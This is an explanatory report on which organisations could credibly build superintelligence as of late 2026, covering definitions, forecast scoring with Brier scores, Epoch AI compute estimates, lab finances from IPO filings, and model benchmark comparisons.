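# Who can credibly build superintelligence, and how much weight to give forecasts from those who do not build it

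## What does it mean to be a credible builder of superintelligence?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans in practically every field of thought. Some companies say they are building it. Many more people, including executives, academics, politicians and professional forecasters, predict when it will arrive or say it never will. Few of them have the chips, staff, money and working models that a serious attempt would take. Judging whether those few also make better predictions requires separate evidence.

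A credible builder of superintelligence is an organisation that intends to build it and already trains frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models in existence. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so a record of producing frontier models is the nearest available evidence that an organisation could.

### Superintelligence, AGI and transformative AI

Discussions of superintelligence also use two other terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, regardless of how it performs on tests.

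Writers often conflate AGI and superintelligence because they expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), a paper on how to tell when a crash programme could build AGI, gives two reasons to expect this. The first is that a human-level machine would keep the advantages computers already have. A program that understood English at high-school level could memorise all of Wikipedia, so it would be superhuman in many areas from the start. The second is that the machine might improve its own design, and the improved version might do the same again, in an "intelligence explosion". The point about memory is hard to dispute, but the explosion is a conjecture, and forecasters disagree widely about how fast it would happen.

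Which companies look close to AGI depends on how AGI is defined. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions in use. OpenAI's is about "most economically valuable work", so a company whose AI does a lot of paid office work looks close. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) instead split human intelligence into ten abilities, adapted psychologists' tests for each, and scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its GPT-5 at 57%, with serious gaps in long-term memory. On that scale OpenAI was a little over halfway at the time, regardless of how well its products sold. If AGI means automating AI research, the evidence is inside the laboratories, and outsiders may not notice when a company achieves this. If transformative AI means a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, as some forecasters define it, no laboratory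 can reach it alone, because hospitals, factories and ministries have to adopt the technology first.

Dates move with definitions too. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Both dates are old by now. The 69-year gap between them is still instructive, since it came out of a single survey. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe the earlier milestone in two ways, as machines outperforming humans at every task and as machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person, which are very different bars. (Language models drafted most of the study's text, and the researchers then checked it.)

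Forecasts are hard to compare partly because people forecast different stages of the same process. A new AI capability first exists inside the company that built it, then comes into wide use, and later affects wages or productivity. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The earliest stage is the relevant one for judging whether someone can credibly build superintelligence.

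### What the label is worth

The US government has recently begun using "superintelligence" in a much weaker sense. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's claim that today's systems increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". But the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, including spam filters.

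Lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein also concluded in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), but only Congress can put one into law. Usage is inconsistent in the meantime. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in a Department of Energy announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model that has reached superintelligence or come close to it, which is near the ordinary meaning.

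An agency or contractor that announces "Super Intelligence" work may thus be describing almost any software that learns or predicts. The label is no more useful for judging which companies could build superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies signed a voluntary "Super Intelligence" accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia. Nvidia is included although its main business is selling chips that other companies use to train models.

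### Builders and everyone around them

Companies that make chips or rent out cloud computing supply the builders of superintelligence, but that doesn't make them builders themselves. These suppliers can have enormous leverage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) shows that a handful of firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the machines that print the finest circuits. But a firm can dominate one of these areas and still have no team that could train a frontier model.

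Funders pay for the work. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 gave it a stake in the outcome, but OpenAI's researchers did the training. Regulators decide what builders may do. The United States had no dedicated frontier-AI regulator in December 2026, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create one in the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous models. Outside evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, test models they did not train. The companies in the accord have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Commentators are everyone else with a view, from academics to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants Congress to ban superintelligence.

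An organisation or a person can hold several roles. Google trains frontier models and also rents computing power to others. Sastry and colleagues' paper on how governments might control AI through its hardware has nineteen authors, five of whom gave OpenAI as an affiliation. So asking what an organisation does in a particular case is safer than sorting the whole field into insiders and outsiders.

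### Intention, capacity and prediction

"We are building superintelligence" can mean that a company wants to build it, is able to build it, or expects to succeed by some date. Each can be true without the others.

Intention is the easiest requirement to meet. Levin and Maas counted several dozen projects around the world that were actively pursuing AGI in 2020. The companies with the most to spend had not yet committed themselves to that aim. Levin and Maas observed that no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, while Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development.

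Building superintelligence takes resources, but how much they help depends on the state of the science. Levin and Maas borrow the idea of a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at once. In their example, the US government could have spent 40% of national income on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still had no atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what the engineering tasks were. By 1942 physicists did know, and more money could speed up the work. In 2020, Levin and Maas thought AGI research had most likely not reached that point. They allowed that it might already have passed it, in which case larger versions of existing models would be enough, or that one last cheap theoretical discovery might make a huge budget unnecessary. Using frontier training as the test of a credible builder assumes that no such discovery will happen.

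Spending heavily on a forecast shows that someone believes it, but not much about whether it is right. The US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on a programme aimed at roughly what people now call AGI, and in Levin and Maas's judgement it badly misread how ready the science was. Levin and Maas also misjudged what the private sector could fund. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of US output at their peaks. Levin and Maas scaled that to some $80 billion a year and thought an AGI effort of that order was effectively beyond the private sector. In October 2025 CNBC ran a story headed "Tech's $380 Billion Splurge", which Sarma and colleagues cite. That sum was spread across several companies and did not all go towards AGI, but private money was clearly no longer the obstacle that Levin and Maas took it for.

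People often combine forecasts with advice. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. Wang's job is good evidence that he knows how large models are made, but weaker evidence that superintelligence is coming soon. It doesn't settle what leaders should do, because two people who accept the same forecast can still weigh the risks and benefits differently.

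### What a frontier model takes

There is little dispute about what building an AI model requires. It takes computing power, or compute, usually from thousands of specialised chips working together; algorithms, which determine how the model is built and how it learns; and data, the text, images and other material it learns from. It also takes people to design the methods, prepare the data and keep the training going, and money to pay for all of this. The compute for training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, cost an estimated $12 million, and budgets have become much larger since.

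These inputs can partly substitute for one another. People made the difference in developing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its developers had about as much data and compute as their predecessors, as Sastry and colleagues note. Compute is still the easiest input for an outsider to check, because chips are housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, whereas a good idea can be kept private.

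A model learns during training, when a computer works through data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model for users, and a company can run many copies at once. Many who claim to be building AI only use inference. This is true of a start-up that sends its customers' questions to another company's model, and of someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can have) and runs it unchanged. Either may have an excellent product without having shown that it could train the next frontier model.

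### Able to build, good at forecasting

Skill at building and skill at forecasting give four combinations.

| | Good at forecasting | Poor at forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to build** | A laboratory head whose stated odds have matched events | An engineer who trains superb models and expects AGI next year, every year |
| **Unable to build** | A superforecaster (someone with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) who has never trained a model | A pundit with no laboratory and no record of checked predictions |

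In principle, someone can be good at building AI, at forecasting, at both, or at neither, because people learn the two skills in different ways. An engineer finds out fairly quickly whether a training run has worked, and improves by fixing what failed. A forecaster improves by making numerical forecasts on many questions and checking them against the answers, which nobody has to do to train a good model.

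The "able" row very probably has people in both columns already. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. If one engineer thinks AGI is nearly certain by 2030 and a colleague thinks it is nearly impossible, one of them will be badly wrong, even though both can build. For the bottom row, research on forecasting tournaments has found that the pooled judgement of skilled generalists can match or beat that of experts, at least on well-specified questions. Deciding which cell a particular person belongs in requires checking their record.

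### How forecasts are scored

Checking a forecaster's record requires forecasts that events can prove wrong. The forecaster must say something like "an 80% chance by the end of 2030" rather than "soon", and must also say what would count as the event happening.

Forecasters often give a median year for AGI, the year by which they see a 50% chance that it will have arrived. In early 2026, the median on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, was about 2033, under the site's own fairly undemanding definition of AGI. If AGI arrived in 2029 or 2040, that would not by itself show that the forecast was bad.

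The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability (as a number between 0 and 1) and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Someone who gives an event an 80% probability scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions.

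If a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and eight of them happen, the average squared error is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. An overconfident forecaster who was certain of all ten would do worse, scoring 0.20, and a noncommittal one who said 50% every time would do worse still, scoring 0.25.

The forecaster in this example is also well calibrated, meaning that events given 80% happened about 80% of the time. But calibration doesn't measure how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't. Another forecaster who gave 90% to the eight events that happened and 10% to the two that did not would score 0.01, far better than 0.16. Judging either skill takes many questions. A single miss at 80% proves very little, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one in five such forecasts.

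Forecasts of superintelligence cannot get a Brier score until it arrives or their deadlines pass. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Anyone can score predictions about nearer events today, such as test results and product releases, but a good record on those may not carry over to an event with no precedent.

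## How can outsiders measure an organisation's capacity to build?

Outsiders can estimate fairly well how much compute and money an organisation has for building a frontier model, mostly from company filings and the size of its data centres. They know less about its staff, and very little about its data or engineering know-how.

The evidence improved in 2026 because SpaceX, which owns an AI laboratory, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for initial public offerings (IPOs), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. US law requires a detailed prospectus, and investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns on its cover that regulators don't vouch for the contents. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 reached the public only through a journalist, and Google and Meta report on their whole businesses. Anthropic's finances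 are therefore the best known among these companies, though not necessarily the strongest.

### Estimating compute

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of five leading laboratories uses. Its unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The figures below, for December 2025, come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

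| Laboratory | Median estimate (millions of H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, and a rough guess at the laboratory's share |
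| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's statements about its own data centres |

Epoch thinks there is a 90% chance that each true figure lies inside its interval. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. Epoch is almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth. (Its later methodology paper puts SpaceXAI slightly higher, at 635,000.)

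The table has gaps. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the analyst Josh You admits knowing little about the in-house AI efforts of Microsoft and Amazon, which might also have a lot of compute. The table also omits Chinese laboratories. Epoch's separate dataset on AI chip ownership, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), groups all Chinese customers together, so it can't show how much compute any one Chinese laboratory has.

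### Converting electricity into chips

Of the five, only OpenAI has published its power capacity year by year. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The amount of computing this supports depends on the chips, because newer ones do more with the same electricity.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the numbers for a rough conversion. In late 2025 OpenAI probably used about 1.48 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for every chip of the newer Blackwell generation. A Hopper chip with its share of the surrounding equipment draws 1,453 watts and counts as 1 H100e. A Blackwell chip draws 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53. So the fleet's average efficiency, and the total, are:

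(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090) watts ≈ 945 H100e per megawatt

1,900 megawatts × 945 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.8 million H100e

The published estimate is a little lower, at 1.74 million, because Epoch adjusts both the power and the chips. OpenAI rounded its power figures, so the true value could be up to 50 megawatts higher or lower. Epoch also suspects that OpenAI's total is more likely to be slightly too low than too high, but it sees a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other building loads, which would leave less for the chips. Together these adjustments raise the median power estimate to 1,950 megawatts.

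The adjustments for chips have the opposite effect, lowering the average from 945 to about 890 H100e per megawatt. The 945 figure leaves out the A100, an older and less efficient chip that Epoch assumes was still in OpenAI's fleet. Chips also start work some time after Nvidia books the sale, probably between six weeks and six months later. The longer this delay, the fewer Blackwell chips OpenAI could have had running by December.

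The biggest risk is misreading what OpenAI meant by "1.9 gigawatts". If the figure meant the power for whole buildings, the estimate would be just over 1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch thinks this is unlikely, partly because that total would be surprisingly low.

Cloud spending gives a second estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch infers OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of each year, then divides it by the rental price of an H100e. For December 2025 this gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million, which agrees well with the power method. The agreement is much looser for December 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000.

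Anthropic's figure for 2024 comes from the same method. Epoch estimates that Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024 and puts the rental price at $1.95 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so $3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) is about 210,000 H100e.

For 2025, Epoch relies on a less reliable source, an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the spending reports, because Anthropic would have had about 75% of OpenAI's power after spending only 42% as much. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. About half of its capacity was probably Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which supply only about 754 H100e per megawatt.

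There is some physical evidence for Anthropic as well. Epoch estimates that Amazon had installed about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at an Indiana campus it reportedly built for Anthropic. Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere, so a total above 1 million is plausible even without the memo.

An H100e measures theoretical speed, based on how many 8-bit arithmetic operations a chip can do per second. Epoch doesn't measure how much of the time the chip sits idle. Theoretical speed can also understate progress. An analysis from November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold.

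### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so measuring a laboratory's capacity by the chips it owns would put Anthropic close to zero. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

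Ranking labs by their parent company's total makes the opposite mistake, because it counts chips the lab doesn't use. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly three times what OpenAI used. But Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of those chips, or 3.4 million, were operational. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI computing serves Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers (including Anthropic) and runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's work accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which makes 46% overall, or about 1.6 million H100e. There is little evidence for either percentage, which is why DeepMind's interval is so wide.

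Meta's total needs a similar correction. It owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which perhaps 1.7 million were running. Around half of those were used to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. The selection systems make Meta a great deal of money, so it has good reason to keep giving them computing power.

The compute an organisation owns can quickly become a poor measure of the compute it uses, as SpaceX shows. Its Colossus data centres, near Memphis, served only its own laboratory, SpaceXAI, until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first and part of the second. By the middle of the year, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus, but only about 1.1 million were left for SpaceXAI. Google then agreed to rent another 110,000 chips from October.

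Even the compute a company has "used" can be counted in different ways. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their own customers, and Epoch counts that compute as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for it. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its customers but bears the cost itself, so Epoch tries to exclude that compute from OpenAI's total. A different choice would change the estimates by around 10% to 25%.

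### Research and inference

A laboratory uses only part of its compute to build its next model, and the rest to run inference for its users. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. The 2025 split left roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents for research and training.

Anthropic leaned more towards research. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports, that it spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. The pattern continued in the first half of 2026, when most of its $8.9 billion compute bill went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to its prospectus (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A laboratory with fewer chips can therefore have as much research compute as a bigger rival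 with more users.

Most research compute goes to experiments. Epoch found that the final training runs, which produce the models people use, took up less than half of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. An organisation that could afford only one large training run would be unable to do the experiments needed to decide what to train.

### What has changed since December 2025

No complete set of newer estimates exists. Epoch last updated its figures on 9 September 2026, but they stop at the end of 2025, apart from the mid-year estimate for SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* has more recent figures for spending. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company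 would spend $50 billion in 2026.

Anthropic has therefore probably narrowed the gap. Some outside analysts expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, though data centres often open late. At the efficiency Anthropic had a year earlier (about 865 H100e per megawatt), 5 gigawatts would supply over 4 million H100e, and newer chips would supply more.

Spending also overstates the growth in chips, because prices have risen. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of AI chips had gone up by about 30% during the year. Anthropic also bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter, according to the prospectus, as cited in *Anthropic, Amended* by the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). That was about half of the quarter's bill, and Anthropic says this compute costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals.

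### People

Staff numbers are easy to find but hard to interpret. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $6.6 million in revenue per employee, just below Nvidia's $7.2 million. That implies a workforce of a few thousand. But the calculation divides the latest 12 months of revenue by the last annual headcount, so it overstates revenue per employee at any company that has been hiring quickly. It also counts a salesperson the same as a senior researcher.

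Job advertisements are more current. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can show a laboratory moving into, say, chip design before it announces anything. However, advertisements are very easy to fake, since a company can advertise jobs it never fills. One advertisement may also stand for several hires.

Departures are harder to count, because famous researchers make news when they leave and most employees don't. The clearest recent case is from 2025, when Meta hired top researchers away from rivals and spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI. The spending is good evidence that Meta was serious, but it doesn't show that the new team could work together or that the rivals had lost anything they couldn't replace.

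Headcount may also matter less as AI does more of the work. Epoch found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A laboratory of 1,000 people with many agents may run more experiments than its size suggests, though heavy use doesn't prove that the research is going faster.

### Data and engineering know-how

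Data is the hardest input for outsiders to measure, because company accounts usually combine its cost with others. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $8 billion on compute. The other $11 billion or so covers salaries, data and everything else. Alphabet, Google's parent, has an even vaguer line in its accounts, which came to nearly $17 billion in 2025. It covers mostly shared AI research, but also philanthropy and legal costs.

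Access to users is a partial substitute. OpenAI serves about a billion people, and their questions and corrections could in principle help it train better models, where its terms allow. SpaceX bought Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, in 2026, and the two teams now develop models together. But user numbers don't show whether the data is good or whether the laboratory uses it.

A laboratory can also get training data by distillation, which means asking another company's model a huge number of questions and training on the answers. Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation. If they are right, some models that seem to prove their makers' ability perform well partly because they were trained on Claude's answers.

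Engineering know-how leaves more evidence. Much of it is unwritten, such as how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, or what to do when training starts to go wrong. Anthropic runs its models on four different families of chip and has built software that decides which job goes where. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus as saying that this took "years of significant investment to build". The company is praising itself to investors, but it does operate at large scale on chips from several suppliers, and it couldn't do so without software of this kind.

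Construction speed is another clue. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get new hardware working, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. Some competitors spent months of that year unable to use their new Blackwell systems because the racks overheated.

Meta's experience shows the risk of inferring know-how from equipment. In late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 GPUs, and Meta never released the model. Finished models are better evidence of know-how than any of these clues.

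### Revenue

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue the measure that is "hardest to game", because customers don't keep paying for something useless. By that measure, Anthropic and OpenAI are both growing very fast. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $40 billion by August, up from $13 billion a year earlier (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*).

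These two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's is a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. For a company growing this fast, the run rate is far above what it has earned. Anthropic's run rate passed $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but its revenue for that quarter was less than $5 billion.

Companies also account for revenue differently. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue and Amazon's cut as a cost. OpenAI recorded only its own 20% share of such sales through Microsoft, and it has received no share since April 2026. OpenAI, a competitor, has estimated that Anthropic's $30 billion in revenue would have been $8 billion lower under OpenAI's rules.

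Some money also passes back and forth between Anthropic and its investors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, rent it computing power, buy its products and compete with it. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their online marketplaces. Most of that presumably came from independent customers, but Anthropic's sales still depend somewhat on its investors, which the revenue total doesn't show.

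Losses are even easier to misread than revenue. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of its notes, a form of debt that converts into shares. Its operating loss was $567 million. OpenAI's operating loss was much worse in 2025, at $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to leaked accounts cited by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A company can keep building through losses that large only if investors continue to fund it.

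### Access to capital

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion.

A laboratory's borrowing shows what people with money at risk think of it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing data centres and chips for Anthropic. Investors arranged much of it in early 2026, before the company's revenue rose sharply. The largest part is $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips, which a specially created company will own and lease to Anthropic for five years.

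Most of that debt is safer than a plain loan to Anthropic because Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the covered lenders accepted 5.75% interest. Others lent $4.5 billion without that promise and wanted 8.5%. Part of the difference compensates the uncovered lenders for being repaid last, so Broadcom's promise is worth at most 2.75 percentage points a year.

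The $4.5 billion is more informative because those lenders were betting on Anthropic itself, although they could recover something by selling the chips. The other $30 billion shows mainly that Broadcom is creditworthy and wants to sell chips. None of the lenders needs Anthropic to build superintelligence, only to pay rent for five years.

### Hard evidence and announcements

Evidence of capacity is hard to fake when producing it costs about as much as having the capacity. A running data centre needs chips, power and cooling, and satellites can photograph it. Epoch's satellite-based model showed SpaceX's second Colossus site still at its first 110,000 chips in January 2026, regardless of the company's plans. Payments already made are nearly as good as evidence, especially when they appear in audited accounts. Suppliers' filings also help, because a supplier has little reason to flatter its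 customer. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through the cloud firms that buy its chips.

Announced deals are much weaker evidence of capacity, because they may not be carried out in full. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on "up to" 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX could be worth $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice.

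Totals for signed commitments depend heavily on what is counted. Within days of Anthropic's first filing, reporters and analysts had put its computing commitments at $542–567 billion, $637 billion and roughly $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amended filing in November listed $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion was due within 12 months. The $70.7 billion is the better guide to what Anthropic will be able to use soon, and its cash and credit would cover twice that amount. Cape Fear Advisors also found $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or that someone can terminate. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027.

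The investor Air Street's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) sensibly counts chips separately as deployed, being installed or announced. It also avoids counting the same chips for both their operator and their tenant. Adding up press releases could count the chips in Colossus several times, because SpaceX, Anthropic and Google could all include them in their totals.

The least informative announcements give no quantity. Mark Zuckerberg promised that Meta's laboratory would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Epoch couldn't estimate this figure because Meta hasn't said whom it counts as a researcher or which compute it means. A company could also raise its compute per researcher by employing fewer researchers.

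## Which organisations had that capacity at the end of 2026?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the most credible builders of superintelligence at the end of 2026. They had the best models, and the chips and money to train better ones. Meta and SpaceXAI also had a lot of computing power, but their models were weaker. Several Chinese developers had models only months behind the best, despite US restrictions on the chips they could buy.

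| Organisations | Evidence that they could build it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | The best models, and over a million H100e each | Nobody knows whether their methods lead to superintelligence |
| Meta, SpaceXAI | Computing power on a similar scale | Weaker models |
| Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers | Models a few months behind the best | Too few advanced chips and, for the start-ups, little income |
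| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Wealth and easy access to chips | Little evidence about their own best models |
| Governments | Money, and legal power over the builders | No frontier models or teams of their own |

This grouping gives most weight to finished models. It sorts organisations by whether they could make a serious attempt, which is a much lower standard than being likely to succeed.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

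Google had Gemini 4 Carbon on the market by late October 2026. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, ranked Fable 5.2 first that month and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores for the three companies' models on individual tests, including these:

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
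|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 73.4% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |

Anthropic chose these tests and compared its model with GPT-6 Astra rather than the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Even so, Google's model did best on business workflows, and all three models did about equally well at reading charts.

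Anthropic also had a large lead on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. But the previous version, Fable 5.1, scored only 17.9%, so a single release took Anthropic from slightly behind OpenAI to about double its score. Another release could presumably reverse that.

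The top three companies have stayed the same for longer than any one of them has held the lead. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast from the time of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, already described them as effectively tied on model quality and placed xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Meta behind them.

Anthropic also has the most striking single result. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day.

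This is better evidence than a test score. A model can do well on a published test because the answers were in its training data, but there was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to train on. Outsiders can also check the proof without trusting Anthropic, whereas they have to trust a company for most of its own test results.

The proof is still weaker evidence about superintelligence than about mathematics. Alpöge guided the approach, although he said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check each of the model's steps. Freelance projects have no such checker, and Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional standard on more than half of them. Superintelligence would also have to excel in fields where mistakes are hard to detect.

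The proof also doesn't show that Anthropic is far ahead of other developers. OpenAI and Google train models that score close to Claude on most shared tests, and a single theorem doesn't show how those models would have done with the same problem and the same mathematician.

### Meta and SpaceXAI

Epoch AI's Josh You included Meta and SpaceXAI among the five developers that probably had the most compute, but added that these were "not necessarily the leaders in model quality".

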